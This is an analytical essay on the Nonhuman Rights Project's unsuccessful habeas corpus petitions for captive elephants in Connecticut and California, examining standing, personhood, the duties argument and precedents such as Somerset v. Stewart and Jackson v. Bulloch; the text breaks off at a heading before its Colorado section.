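# The Nonhuman Rights Project's elephant cases in Connecticut, California and Colorado

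## What the Nonhuman Rights Project asks courts to do

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) is an American nonprofit that goes to court to win legal rights for animals. Since 2017 it has asked judges in several states to free captive elephants, including those of the Commerford Zoo in Connecticut, the Fresno and Los Angeles zoos in California, and the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado. Each time it used habeas corpus, the court procedure that makes whoever holds a detainee justify the detention or end it. The NhRP lost every case in these three states, though the judges gave different reasons.

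Steven Wise, a lawyer who spent more than thirty years on animal protection cases and died in 2024, founded the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) in 1996. *World's First Habeas Corpus Order Issued On Behalf Of An Elephant*, an NhRP press release (Lauren Choplin, 2018), describes the group's mission as turning "at least some nonhuman animals" from legal things, which cannot hold rights, into legal persons, which can. The NhRP picks its clients from among great apes, elephants, dolphins and whales, which it regards as scientifically proven to be autonomous. It filed its first cases in New York in December 2013, for four chimpanzees.

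The NhRP's strategy relies on the common law, which judges make and change through their decisions. The NhRP argues that because judges made animals property, judges can reconsider that status without waiting for a legislature. New York's highest court considered this argument at the greatest length in the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, wrote for a 5–2 majority that refused the writ, and the two dissenters wrote at far greater length than the majority.

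### Habeas corpus, legal persons and standing

A habeas corpus case starts with a petition, which names the detainee and the holder and states the facts that allegedly make the detention unlawful. The judge decides whether the petition makes a prima facie case, meaning that it would justify relief if the facts alleged were true. If so, the judge can issue the writ itself, which requires the holder to bring the detainee to court. The judge can instead issue an order to show cause, which requires the holder to justify the detention without bringing the detainee to court, a more practical option for an elephant. In either case, the judge frees the detainee or dismisses the case only after the holder has filed an answer (the "return") and both sides have presented evidence.

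The NhRP presses hard for an order to show cause because courts usually hold no hearing without one. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley*, Justice Barbara Jaffe (2015) recounted that at the start of the 2013 chimpanzee cases, two judges refused the order after hearing only from the NhRP, and a third refused it without hearing from anyone.

A writ of habeas corpus can be directed at a private party as well as a government. Judges have used it to remove wives from the homes of abusive husbands and to move children from one guardian to another, so the NhRP thinks a zoo director must answer it as a prison warden would.

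It is harder to settle who can be the detainee. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, and legal persons have never been the same group as human beings. In the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Verified Petition* (2017), which opened the Connecticut litigation, its lawyers listed corporations, New Zealand's Whanganui River, a Sikh scripture and a Hindu idol among the nonhumans that some legal system has made into persons. They added that enslaved people in Connecticut were human beings but not legal persons until the state abolished slavery in 1848. These examples show only that being an elephant does not automatically rule a client out.

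DiFiore thought the comparison to corporations useless. She reasoned that corporations are constructs through which humans act, that they bear legal duties, and that courts have denied them habeas corpus anyway because nobody can hold a corporation in custody. Judge Jenny Rivera replied in dissent that this last point doesn't apply to an elephant, which has a body and can be locked up.

Standing requires that whoever brings a case, or is represented in it, has a legally protected interest at stake. Without standing, a court lacks subject matter jurisdiction, the power to hear that kind of case, and must dismiss. An elephant case raises two standing problems. The NhRP has no existing relationship with the elephant, so it must qualify as a next friend, someone allowed to sue on behalf of a detainee who cannot. New York's statute lets "one acting on his behalf" file, and when a university objected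 that the NhRP had no substantial relationship with its chimpanzees, Jaffe found no such requirement in the law. The elephant also needs a protected interest of its own. If only legal persons have such interests, a judge can dismiss the case before considering the evidence about elephants.

### The standard petition

The Nonhuman Rights Project's petitions vary little from state to state. In a typical one, *Petition for a Common Law Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2023), its lawyers asked a California appeals court to recognize that three African elephants at the Fresno zoo have the right to bodily liberty, meaning freedom from unlawful confinement, "and no other right."

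Seven scientists supplied declarations. Five of them, including Cynthia Moss and Joyce Poole, who have each studied wild elephants for more than forty years, wrote about elephants in general. They mainly argue that elephants are autonomous, meaning that they direct their behavior by "some non-observable, internal cognitive process" and do not merely react by reflex. The scientists also say that elephants have long memories in which they accumulate social knowledge, and that they plan, teach, cooperate and are aware of death. Poole's affidavit in Happy's case describes some of the observations that support these claims. Researchers have seen elephants wince when another elephant stretched her trunk toward a live wire, put food in the mouths of elephants who could not use their own trunks, and stand guard over their dead.

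The main evidence for self-awareness is the mirror test. A researcher secretly puts a colored mark on an elephant's forehead, where the elephant can see it only in a mirror, and watches whether she uses the reflection to investigate it. Happy, an Asian elephant, was the first elephant to pass. The Fresno petition also attributes this ability to Asian elephants, so the evidence bears less directly on the three African elephants at Fresno.

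Zoos have barely contested the evidence about elephants' minds, and DiFiore called the main findings "essentially undisputed." Whether captivity harms elephants is more disputed. In Happy's case, the NhRP presented evidence that wild elephants are active for more than twenty hours a day and walk for miles, while captive elephants can develop arthritis and isolated ones can become depressed and aggressive. The Bronx Zoo's chief veterinarian answered that Happy was healthy and that moving her would endanger her. DiFiore also noted that the NhRP's experts had not commented on Happy's own circumstances, which was a weakness in its evidence. In Fresno, the NhRP filed two declarations that specifically discussed one of the elephants, Mabu.

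The lawyers argue that elephants should have a right to liberty because they are autonomous. They say habeas corpus protects the power to decide where to go, what to do and whom to be with, and that it should protect elephants because they have this power and zoos take most of it away. To show the importance of self-determination in common law, they cite human cases such as *Thor v. Superior Court* (1993), in which California's supreme court upheld a prisoner's right to refuse life-sustaining treatment.

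DiFiore rejected the premise that autonomy grounds a right to liberty. She wrote that the writ protects humans "because they are humans," and that a capacity for autonomy or intelligence does not qualify anyone to seek it. Jaffe, a more sympathetic judge, had also observed that autonomy had not so far been a basis for granting rights. Rivera called the majority's reasoning circular because it assumed an answer to the question before the court, which was whether the law should recognize a liberty right in some nonhumans. She seems right, but circular reasoning by the majority does not prove that autonomy grounds the right, and the NhRP needs that premise.

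The argument from equality, which the Nonhuman Rights Project (2016) put under a separate heading in an appeal for the chimpanzee Tommy, needs the same premise. It holds that the law should treat like beings alike, so if autonomy entitles a human to liberty, a judge should not refuse it to an autonomous animal merely because of its species. Jaffe quoted a legal scholar's caution that such analogies work only if the shared traits are the ones that matter for having rights. Someone who believes that humans are entitled to liberty because they are human will not accept that the cases are alike.

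If they win, the lawyers want the elephants moved to a sanctuary, or to a "rewilding" facility if possible. No one proposes setting the elephants free. The sanctuary that offered to take Happy has 2,300 acres, compared with roughly one acre at the Bronx Zoo, but it is still an enclosure, and this has seriously hurt the NhRP's case. New York judges have held that habeas corpus is for people entitled to immediate release, and DiFiore treated the request for a transfer as an implicit admission that Happy had no right to be free. The best reply is that judges have long used the writ to move children between custodians, and no one takes that to mean that children have no liberty worth protecting.

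### Why the petitions leave welfare law alone

The NhRP does not allege that the zoos break animal welfare statutes, because its complaint is that the animal is detained at all. In Tommy's case, its lawyer told the court that the owners were complying with the law. A successful welfare claim would get an animal better conditions, or perhaps a different owner, but the animal would remain a thing without a right to liberty. Welfare statutes do not address bodily liberty, so in the NhRP's view complying with them cannot make a detention lawful. The NhRP cites conditions as evidence of how far captivity stops an elephant from living as an autonomous animal.

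Setting the statutes aside made the NhRP's case much harder. A habeas petitioner must show that the detention is unlawful, and the NhRP was left with only a common law right that no American court had recognized for an animal. DiFiore emphasized that Happy's confinement was authorized and, by all indications, complied with state and federal law.

### Somerset's case

The NhRP cites *Somerset v. Stewart*, decided in London in 1772, as a precedent. Charles Steuart had bought James Somerset in Virginia and brought him to England, where Somerset ran away. Steuart had him seized and put on a ship bound for Jamaica, to be sold. Three abolitionists petitioned for habeas corpus. Lord Mansfield's court issued the writ, and Steuart's side filed a return. Only then did Mansfield rule that the return gave no sufficient reason for holding Somerset, and free him.

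Mansfield made the holder answer before considering whether an enslaved man could hold a right to liberty, and the NhRP asks courts to follow the same order. It told Jaffe that she "need not make an initial judicial determination" that chimpanzees were persons before ordering the university to respond. Mansfield's case also helps the NhRP because strangers brought it against a private holder on behalf of someone whom slaveholders treated as property.

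This is a good argument for granting a hearing, but a weaker one for ruling in an elephant's favor. Mansfield wrote that slavery was "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law," meaning enacted law. Steuart could point to no such law that sufficed, whereas a modern zoo can cite statutes and regulations written on the understanding that zoos may keep elephants. Somerset was also a human being. DiFiore called the dissenters' use of such history an "odious comparison," and Jaffe too had declined to treat the past mistreatment of humans as an appropriate analogy. Judge Rowan Wilson, the other dissenter in Happy's case, answered that nobody was equating enslaved people with elephants. His point was that judges had used the writ for people who had almost no legal rights at the time.

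### The New York rulings

Tommy was a chimpanzee who lived in a shed on a trailer sales lot. In his appeal, *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), Justice Karen Peters ruled that rights depend on the capacity to bear duties, which chimpanzees lack. She drew on social contract theory, in which society grants rights to those who accept responsibilities in return. In a footnote, she conceded that some humans cannot bear duties either, but said that humans collectively can.

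In 2015 Jaffe signed an order to show cause for Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees used in research at Stony Brook University. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reported that the document was also headed a writ of habeas corpus until an amendment removed those words. Jaffe heard both sides and dismissed the case because *Lavery* bound her. Justice Tracey Bannister issued a similar order for Happy in November 2018, then sent the case to the Bronx, where another judge dismissed it.

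Earlier in 2018 the state's highest court had declined to hear Tommy's case. Judge Eugene Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, agreed with that decision on procedural grounds but criticized the lower court's reasoning. He wrote that infants and comatose adults have no duties, yet no one would deny them habeas corpus. He thought judges should ask whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty rather than whether it fits the definition of a person. The NhRP changed its argument accordingly. In 2017 it had argued that elephants were "persons," but by 2023 it was telling the Fresno court that personhood was not the question.

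In 2022, the majority in Happy's case returned to the argument about duties. DiFiore added that a ruling for Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" and threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership. She said there was no clear standard for which species qualified, and that any change should come from the legislature. Wilson replied that *Lavery* had confused those who can confer rights with those who can hold them. He would have sent the case back for a hearing to weigh Happy's interest in release against the value of keeping her. Rivera would have granted the writ outright. Happy died in May 2026. That October, Fahey (2026), by then retired, urged Hawai‘i's supreme court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* to give two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo the hearing on the merits that New York had refused Happy.

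## Connecticut: the Commerford Zoo elephants

The Commerford Zoo, a private company in Goshen, Connecticut, kept three elephants named Beulah, Minnie and Karen. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Verified Petition for a Common Law Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2017), Beulah, an Asian elephant, came from the wild in Myanmar in 1967 and had belonged to the zoo since 1973. Karen, an African elephant, came from the wild around 1983 and had belonged to the zoo since 1984. Minnie, also Asian, had been there since at least 1989.

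According to the petition, the zoo trucked the elephants to county fairs, where they did tricks and gave rides under threat of the bullhook, a pole with a metal hook used to control elephants. It also rented them out for weddings and other private events, and one elephant had to enter the Cathedral of St. John the Divine in New York City. The NhRP added that federal officials had frequently cited the zoo for violating the Animal Welfare Act. The zoo never had to answer these allegations in court, because no judge in either Connecticut case ordered it to respond.

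### The first petition

The NhRP filed its first petition on November 13, 2017, in the Superior Court for Litchfield, the district that includes Goshen. Connecticut's rules seem to favor the petitioner at this stage, because a judge may refuse the writ only if the court lacks jurisdiction, the relief is unavailable, or the petition is "wholly frivolous on its face." The NhRP wanted the elephants moved to a sanctuary near Sacramento, California, run by the Performing Animal Welfare Society (PAWS), and had set up a trust to pay for their care there. A Connecticut statute allows trusts for animals, and the NhRP argued that because only persons can be beneficiaries of a trust, the three elephants were already legal persons.

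Judge Bentivegna (2017), in *Nonhuman Rights Project v. R.W. Commerford & Sons*, refused the writ on December 26 for two reasons. The first was that the NhRP lacked standing. He agreed that elephants cannot sue for themselves, but he held that a next friend must have a significant relationship with the detainee, and the NhRP had alleged none. He took this requirement from *Whitmore v. Arkansas*, a 1990 decision of the US Supreme Court, and from federal judges who had read it strictly. In one of their cases, a public defender and a concerned citizen had petitioned for a man captured in Afghanistan, and the judges turned both away because neither had a prior relationship with him. Bentivegna also looked at child custody, where Connecticut lets only parents, guardians and some foster parents use habeas corpus. If elephants were persons, he wrote, the zoo would be "more akin to parents" than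 the NhRP. Such a rule makes it very hard to bring a case for captive elephants, since the people who have a relationship with them are mostly the people who hold them.

His second reason was that the petition was wholly frivolous. He found that it had no possibility of victory, which was the test he used, because the NhRP could not name any authority that had held an elephant to be a person. He suggested that the NhRP try the state's animal cruelty laws. The NhRP asked him to reconsider and to let it amend the petition to address the missing relationship. He refused both requests in a further opinion on February 27, 2018.

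On appeal, several scholars filed briefs supporting the NhRP. Tribe (2018), a professor of constitutional law at Harvard, challenged the first reason in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Laurence H. Tribe*. He argued that the relationship requirement came from a passing remark in *Whitmore* and that Connecticut had never adopted it. The second claim is doubtful, because the Connecticut Supreme Court had applied *Whitmore*'s standards in a death penalty case and had listed a significant relationship among them.

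The second reason was easier to attack. *Brief of Amici Curiae Justin Marceau, Samuel Wiseman, and Brandon L. Garrett* (2018) described how often judges have put habeas corpus to new uses. In the seventeenth century, English judges used it to protect abused wives, whom the law then regarded as their husbands' property. In 2008 the US Supreme Court extended it to foreigners held at Guantanamo Bay, while admitting that it had never before recognized constitutional rights for people in their position. The three professors concluded that a claim is not frivolous just because it is novel. They seem right, since the first case of any kind would be frivolous on Bentivegna's reasoning, though a claim that is not frivolous can still lose.

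### From next friend to personhood

The appeal failed on a ground that Bentivegna had not used. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. R.W. Commerford & Sons, Inc* (2019), released on August 20, Judge Keller wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel of the Connecticut Court of Appeals that a next friend does not become a party to the case, because the detainee remains the real party in interest. She reasoned that the detainee must therefore have standing, because a next friend cannot confer it on someone who has none. If the elephants lacked standing, the NhRP's relationship with them made no difference, so she did not rule on that relationship.

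Keller then gave several reasons why an elephant has no legally protected interest that the zoo might have harmed. She saw no indication that anyone had ever intended habeas corpus for animals, whatever their "purported autonomous characteristics," and no Connecticut case in which an animal or its representative had sued to vindicate the animal's own rights. Connecticut law generally treats animals as property. She conceded that a lack of precedent was "not necessarily dispositive," and went on to argue that elephants cannot bear legal duties.

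The habeas statute refers to a "person," and she also found no Connecticut statute that defines a person to include an animal. Corporations can be persons, but she noted that people form and govern them for the benefit of human beings. Legislators had recently reformed habeas law without indicating that they wanted it to cover animals, so she thought judges should leave the matter to them.

Keller held that elephants are not persons and so have no protected interest. Without one, they lack standing, so the NhRP cannot be their next friend and the court has no jurisdiction. But the petition had asked the court to decide whether the common law should recognize elephants as persons, and Keller answered that question as a condition of hearing the case. The NhRP had filed affidavits from five experts on elephants, but no court held a hearing on them. Keller acknowledged in a footnote that elephants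 are "magnificent animals" with emotional and intellectual capacities. More evidence of those capacities would not have helped, because the experts did not claim that elephants can bear legal duties.

The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Petition for Certification* (2019), which asked the Connecticut Supreme Court to take the case, argued that Keller had decided the merits while claiming to rule only on standing. It quoted that court's statements that standing "is not an inquiry into the merits" and that a party needs only an "arguably" protected interest. Before she ruled, Tribe had warned against confusing the two, citing *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could hear challenges from Guantanamo detainees but left open whether their detention was lawful.

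Keller had quoted a test that asks only for a "possibility" that someone has harmed a protected interest. The test can be read in her favor, as requiring the interest to exist for certain and leaving only the harm in doubt. But that reading is hard to reconcile with "arguably," and the NhRP has the better argument. The difference mattered because Connecticut's rules required the judge to issue the writ if the court had jurisdiction, the petition was not wholly frivolous and relief was available. The zoo would then have had to come forward and justify itself. Because she stopped at standing, Keller never had to decide whether Bentivegna was right to call the petition frivolous.

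The Nonhuman Rights Project also complained that it had never had a fair chance to address duties, because its appeal was about its relationship with the elephants. Keller had anticipated such a complaint and pointed to at least ten pages on personhood in the NhRP's brief. The NhRP replied that those pages were only a summary and did not focus on duties. Either way, a group of philosophers had filed a full argument about duties nine months before Keller ruled.

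### Elephants and the social compact

The first section of Connecticut's constitution refers to a "social compact." To explain the phrase, Keller quoted a 1995 state supreme court decision, which said that individuals are born with natural rights and give up some of their liberty in exchange for protection when they consent to be governed. She combined this with the claim in *Lavery*, the New York chimpanzee case, that rights have historically come with duties, and with law professor Richard Cupp's view that our form of government is founded on both rights and duties. An elephant cannot bear the duties that the compact requires, so in her view it cannot hold the rights either.

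The obvious objection, which Judge Fahey had made in New York, is that many humans cannot bear duties either. Andrews, Comstock and colleagues (2018) repeated it in Connecticut in *Brief of Amici Curiae Philosophers*, citing infants and some people with cognitive disabilities. Keller did not reply. She could have used Justice Peters's answer in *Lavery*, that humans collectively can bear duties, but that answer abandons the original test. An infant would then have rights because she belongs to a species whose members can usually bear duties, and someone would have to explain why species membership should matter more than the individual's own characteristics.

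The twelve philosophers also argued that the duties argument gets social contract theory backward. In Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, people have natural rights before any contract and give up rights when they make one. The contract turns persons into citizens, but it cannot create persons, because there would be nobody to agree to it. Some persons, such as infants, never agree to it. The passage that Keller quoted supports the philosophers, since it describes individuals who are born with rights and then surrender some of them. As the Nonhuman Rights Project noted, the passage mentions neither duties nor responsibilities.

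This is a good answer to Keller, but it does not show that elephants are persons. Someone can believe that natural rights come before any contract and that only humans have them. Andrews and colleagues also argued that no definition of a person can include every human and exclude every other animal without being arbitrary. They thought autonomy was enough to make an elephant a person. They also suggested that the three elephants belonged to the human community, because the animals depended on their keepers and dealt with people every day. By that reasoning, most pets and farm animals would seem to be persons too.

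Keller wrote that a ruling for the elephants would "upend this state's legal system" by letting highly intelligent animals, if not all animals, bring lawsuits. The Nonhuman Rights Project answered in its *Supplemental Brief of Plaintiff-Appellant* (2019), filed in the second case, that Connecticut had allowed trusts for animals for a decade with no reported case of an animal trying to enforce its rights under one. It added that courts in Argentina and Colombia had granted habeas corpus to animals without upending their legal systems. The Colombian example is weak because a higher court had overruled the decision, as the NhRP acknowledged in its 2017 petition.

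The trust statute, which Keller did not discuss, is a better example. It shows that an animal can have one legal benefit and remain property in every other respect. However, the legislature created that benefit, which fits Keller's view that legislators should decide what rights animals have.

### *Jackson v. Bulloch*

The NhRP's strongest authority was the Connecticut case *Jackson v. Bulloch* (1837). James Mars, a formerly enslaved abolitionist, sought habeas corpus for Nancy Jackson, an enslaved woman who was a stranger to him. The state's highest court freed her, even though it said that enslaved people were not parties to the social compact in the state constitution. The NhRP and Tribe both relied on the case, and the NhRP considered it binding, but Keller never mentioned it.

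*Jackson* is good evidence against Bentivegna's relationship requirement, because Mars had no relationship with the woman he helped. It also undermines the social compact argument, because Jackson won her liberty even though she was outside the compact. The NhRP also used the case to show that a next friend can act for someone who has no standing, arguing that Jackson lacked standing because she was enslaved. This argument is less convincing, because the NhRP's 2017 petition cited a 1784 Connecticut case in which a court issued the writ at the request of an enslaved man, and Tribe cited a similar case from New York. If enslaved people could petition in their own names, Jackson may have had standing.

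Keller could also have answered that Jackson was a human being. That would have been short and fairly strong, although she would have had to rely openly on species instead of duties. Her failure to discuss a decision of a higher court in her own state is the most serious flaw in the opinion.

The flaw did not affect the outcome. The full appeals court declined to reconsider, and the Connecticut Supreme Court refused to take the case in 2019. Keller's ruling stood, and Colorado's supreme court later relied on it.

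### The second petition

On June 11, 2018, while the first appeal was pending, the NhRP filed a second, nearly identical petition in Tolland, a different judicial district. Connecticut sends the habeas petitions of convicted prisoners to Tolland, but other habeas petitions belong in the district where the detainee is. The Tolland court transferred the case to Litchfield, where Judge Shaban dismissed it on February 13, 2019, as a successive petition, meaning one that repeats an earlier one. The petitioner, zoo, elephants, grounds and relief sought were the same as in the first petition.

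The NhRP appealed again. After Keller ruled in the first case, it got permission to file its supplemental brief, which gave nine reasons why her decision was "clearly wrong." They included *Jackson*, the infants and the trust statute, but the court did not address any of them. Judge Alvord, writing for a new panel in the Connecticut Court of Appeals' *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. R.W. Commerford & Sons, Inc.* (2020), explained that only the full court can overrule a panel, and the NhRP had not asked it to hear the appeal. Steven Wise, arguing for the NhRP, conceded both points. On May 19, 2020, the panel upheld the dismissal because Minnie, and therefore the NhRP, lacked standing. It did not decide whether Shaban's own ground for dismissal was correct.

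The judges were annoyed that Wise had chosen Tolland. He told them he had done so because its judges worked on habeas cases every day, and one of his colleagues compared this to sending a complex lawsuit to a specialist court. Alvord wrote that the panel was "extremely troubled" by the suggestion that Bentivegna had not known enough about habeas corpus. She wrote that someone who loses before one trial judge should appeal rather than ask another trial judge to overrule the first.

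The NhRP did have one decent procedural point. A few months earlier, the state supreme court had explained that a trial judge must either decline a habeas petition at the outset or issue the writ, but Shaban had dismissed the petition without issuing the writ. Alvord declined to call this an error, given the case's unusual history, and added that sending the case back would achieve nothing because the trial court would have to decline the petition for lack of jurisdiction.

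### What happened to the elephants

Two of the three elephants died during the litigation. Wise told Alvord's panel that he believed Karen had died in March 2019, and that he had not heard at the time because he had no access to the elephants. If he was right, she was already dead when he argued the first appeal that April and when Keller's August opinion treated all three as alive. Beulah had also died by September 26, when the NhRP asked the Connecticut Supreme Court to take the case. One Green Planet, a website promoting a petition for Minnie, reported that Beulah had collapsed several times at a fair before her death.

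Minnie was left without other elephants. The petition *Take Action to #FreeMinnie to Sanctuary*, on ThePetitionSite, reports that PAWS and The Elephant Sanctuary in Tennessee both offered to take her for life at no cost to the zoo. Another petition, *Transfer Minnie the elephant to an accredited sanctuary*, describes her as retired from performing and living in a barn with a concrete floor, and adds that the public has not seen her outside since 2019. These campaigners' accounts are hard to check because she lives on private property.

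Federal inspectors noted that she was there on March 9, 2023, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project. The group told its supporters that the best it could do for her in the foreseeable future was to watch for animal welfare violations that might lead to a serious investigation. In *Four Lonely Elephants*, a campaign page on a website that was taking donations for 2026, CompassionWorks International still lists her among four American elephants who live without other elephants and asks the government to send her to a sanctuary.

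## California: the Fresno and Los Angeles zoo elephants

The Nonhuman Rights Project's (NhRP's) first California case concerned three African elephants at the Fresno Chaffee Zoo, which a nonprofit corporation runs. Nolwazi and her daughter Amahle came from a national park in Eswatini, in southern Africa, and were among seventeen elephants that three American zoos imported in 2016. *Amahle, Nolwazi, and Mabu*, an NhRP web page about the case, draws on the journalist Charles Siebert's account of the deal. The reserves' managers thought they had too many elephants for their drought-stricken land, and planned to slaughter some if nobody took them. The zoos agreed to donate $450,000. Siebert wrote that the managers ignored offers to take the elephants elsewhere in Africa. The third elephant, a male named Vusmusi, had come from the San Diego Zoo Safari Park in 2015. The Fresno zoo hoped to breed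 all three.

The zoo had spent $55.7 million remodeling its elephant exhibit, which covers about four acres. Keith Lindsay, an elephant expert who supported the NhRP, estimated that the elephants could use about three acres. He wrote that the animals spent at least half of each day in a barn and, when outside, could not walk more than 100 yards in any direction.

### From San Francisco to Fresno

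The NhRP filed its habeas petition on May 3, 2022, in San Francisco, about 150 miles from the Fresno zoo. The California court that receives a habeas petition normally decides it, but a judge may transfer it to the county of confinement if it challenges the conditions in which an inmate lives. The zoo asked for a transfer on that ground. The NhRP replied that it was challenging the elephants' detention itself, whatever the conditions.

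Judge Richard Ulmer granted the transfer of the case to Fresno in July. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2022), which asked an appeals court to reverse him, quotes his finding of "little distinction between 'conditions' of confinement and 'legality' of confinement in this case." He reasoned that the NhRP considered any zoo unacceptable and a sanctuary the only proper place for elephants. The NhRP feared that a Fresno judge who accepted this description would be more likely to reject its habeas petition outright. The appeals court refused to reverse the transfer.

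Ulmer's description is not quite right, because a prisoner who says he should not be in prison can describe his cell without turning his case into a complaint about conditions. But the prisoner wants to go home, while the NhRP wanted the elephants moved to a better enclosure. That choice of remedy, which had already hurt the NhRP in New York, made the zoo's argument plausible.

In August the NhRP offered to drop the case if the zoo sent the elephants to a sanctuary, and the zoo declined. The NhRP then asked the Fresno court to return the case to San Francisco. The Fresno Chaffee Zoo argued in its *Opposition to Petitioner's Notice of Motion and Motion* (2022) that habeas corpus has "no application to elephants residing in a zoo." It said the case involved no "inmates" and no "confinement" as the Penal Code uses the word. It also accused the NhRP of "an extraordinary effort at forum shopping,"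 since San Francisco had no connection with the parties. The accusation has some merit, especially after the NhRP's filing in Tolland, Connecticut. But five days before filing its opposition, the zoo had itself sought a different judge, using a California rule that lets a party remove one without proving bias. The case passed from Judge Stephanie Negin to Judge Mark Cullers.

Cullers kept the case in Fresno. By October the court had missed its sixty-day deadline to rule, and the NhRP asked for a ruling. On October 18 Cullers asked the zoo for an informal response to the petition, a milder step than an order to show cause. He withdrew the request the next day and wrote that a judge designated for habeas petitions would rule shortly. The case went to the criminal division, where Judge Arlan Harrell took it over.

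On November 11, four days before Harrell ruled, the zoo sent Vusmusi back to San Diego and brought in Mabu, a 32-year-old male, from the Reid Park Zoo in Tucson. Vusmusi had not bred successfully, while Mabu had fathered more than ten calves. Reid Park Zoo's *Mabu the African Elephant Has Moved* compared the transfer to how males commonly move between herds in the wild, and said that a zoo breeding program had recommended it. The NhRP got no notice. It considered Vusmusi no longer covered by the lawsuit and later took on Mabu as a client instead.

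### Harrell's state custody requirement

Harrell denied the petition on November 15, 2022. The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) quotes his order in its next petition, filed in the state appeals court. He held that anyone seeking habeas corpus "must be in actual or constructive state custody" when they file. Constructive custody covers people whom the state restrains without locking them up, such as parolees. The NhRP had not shown that California held the elephants in either kind of custody, so Harrell concluded that he lacked jurisdiction.

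He therefore never considered whether an elephant can be a legal person or have a right to liberty, and he did not object to the NhRP's standing. His reasoning did not depend on the detainees being elephants, so it would also prevent a woman locked in a private house from using habeas corpus.

The NhRP's first reply was based on the text of the law. Under section 1473 of the Penal Code, a person "unlawfully imprisoned or restrained of their liberty, under any pretense" may seek the writ. That wording does not limit the writ to confinement by the state, and California's first habeas statute, from 1850, used nearly the same language.

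The NhRP also cited cases in which Californians had used the writ against private holders. *Ex parte The Queen of the Bay* (1850), before the state's supreme court, concerned several women of a Pacific island royal family whom pirates had kidnapped and brought to San Francisco. A habeas petition freed them. In 1856, a slaveholder in San Bernardino tried to take Bridget "Biddy" Mason and others to Texas, where he might have sold them. She got a petition before Benjamin Hayes, a judge in Los Angeles, who declared all fourteen people the man claimed as slaves "free forever."

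*In re Kyle* (1947) is less dramatic but may be more useful, because it is more recent and involves an ordinary family. A father sought habeas corpus after his daughter's mother refused to return her from a visit. The court ordered the mother to hand the girl over, although the state had never had custody of her. Harrell's defenders could treat child custody as a special branch of habeas law, but that would not explain the use of habeas corpus for the kidnapped women.

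The precedents Harrell cited give his rule little support. In *In re Sodersten* (2007), a prisoner argued that prosecutors had withheld evidence at his trial. In *People v. Villa* (2009), federal officials in Alabama had detained a man because of a 1989 California drug conviction, and he lost because California itself was no longer restraining him. Both men were challenging state criminal cases, so it made sense to ask whether the state still had custody of them. That question has no obvious purpose when the detainer is a private party and there is no conviction to challenge. The NhRP said that neither decision mentioned private detention, and that no other California court had rejected a petition on Harrell's ground.

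Finally, the NhRP argued that Harrell had in effect suspended habeas corpus for everyone in private detention. California's constitution forbids suspending the writ unless public safety requires it during a rebellion or invasion. This argument adds little to the others, because it works only if the writ covered private detention in the first place, and in that case Harrell had already misread the statute. It would matter more if legislators had tried to remove private detention from the law.

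The NhRP seems clearly right about private detention, and Colorado's supreme court later accepted that the writ can reach private holders. But winning on this point would still have left the harder question of whether elephants have the right that the writ protects.

### Two denials without reasons

The NhRP brought its new petition to the appeals court in February 2023, this time for Amahle, Nolwazi and Mabu. On May 17 it wrote to the judges urging them to rule, and they did so the next day. The California Court of Appeal's one-sentence *Order* (2023) identifies the petition by its title and filing date and denies it.

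The NhRP petitioned the California Supreme Court in August. Supporters of the petition included Edwin Cameron, a retired judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, the philosophers Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum, a group of rabbis and scholars of Judaism, and a former elephant manager. The court denied the petition on December 13, 2023, and gave no reason either.

These denials ended the case and left the elephants at the zoo, but they do not show why the judges ruled as they did. The judges may have agreed with Harrell about state custody, thought he was wrong but that elephants have no right to liberty, or found a procedural fault. The denials are therefore weak evidence that California law requires state custody or excludes elephants. Harrell's order does not settle these questions either, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

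In its *Statement on Denial of California Habeas Corpus Petition* (2023), the NhRP fairly said that the ruling was final but was not an "exoneration" of the zoo. The group also called its evidence of the elephants' suffering "irrefutable." That claim is harder to accept because no judge had ever required the zoo to contest the evidence.

### Billy and Tina

The second case concerned two Asian elephants at the city-owned Los Angeles Zoo. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Billy and Tina*, Billy was captured in Malaysia before he was a year old, and the zoo later bought him for $7,000. He lived there for most of the next four decades, usually apart from other elephants. Tina, born in 1966, spent forty years in a casino and then in circuses, until federal officials confiscated her and her companion Jewel in 2009 for neglect and mistreatment. The San Diego Zoo lent Tina and Jewel to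 the Los Angeles Zoo.

Jewel died in 2023, and another female, Shaunzi, less than a year later. In April 2025 the zoo announced that Billy and Tina would move to the Tulsa Zoo in Oklahoma. The Los Angeles Zoo's *Statement on Billy and Tina's Arrival at the Tulsa Zoo* (2025) explained that the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which accredits American zoos, requires at least three elephants in a herd because elephants are social. This was a good reason to move the pair, but a sanctuary with other elephants could also have given them a herd. City councilman Bob Blumenfield proposed halting the move until the council could consider sanctuaries.

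The NhRP prepared a habeas petition and asked for an emergency order to stop the transfer, but it had trouble filing the papers. In a 2025 fundraising email, *What elephants like Billy and Tina deserve*, its executive director, Christopher Berry, described going to the courthouse on Friday, May 16. Clerks in the civil division sent him to the criminal division, which handles habeas cases, and the criminal division turned him away. He heard a clerk explain on the telephone, "They're not at a prison; they're being held at the zoo." The petition was rejected several more times before a local lawyer persuaded the presiding criminal judge to accept it on Tuesday, May 20. The zoo had started moving the elephants early that morning, before the council had voted on Blumenfield's motion.

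Berry blamed the delay on a legal system that has no category for animals as litigants. But part of the problem was that the court sends habeas petitions to criminal judges, whose petitioners are mostly prisoners, so a petition for a human in private detention might also have confused the clerks. No one can know whether an earlier filing would have kept the elephants in California, but the ruling that followed suggests it would not have.

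### Ryan's ruling

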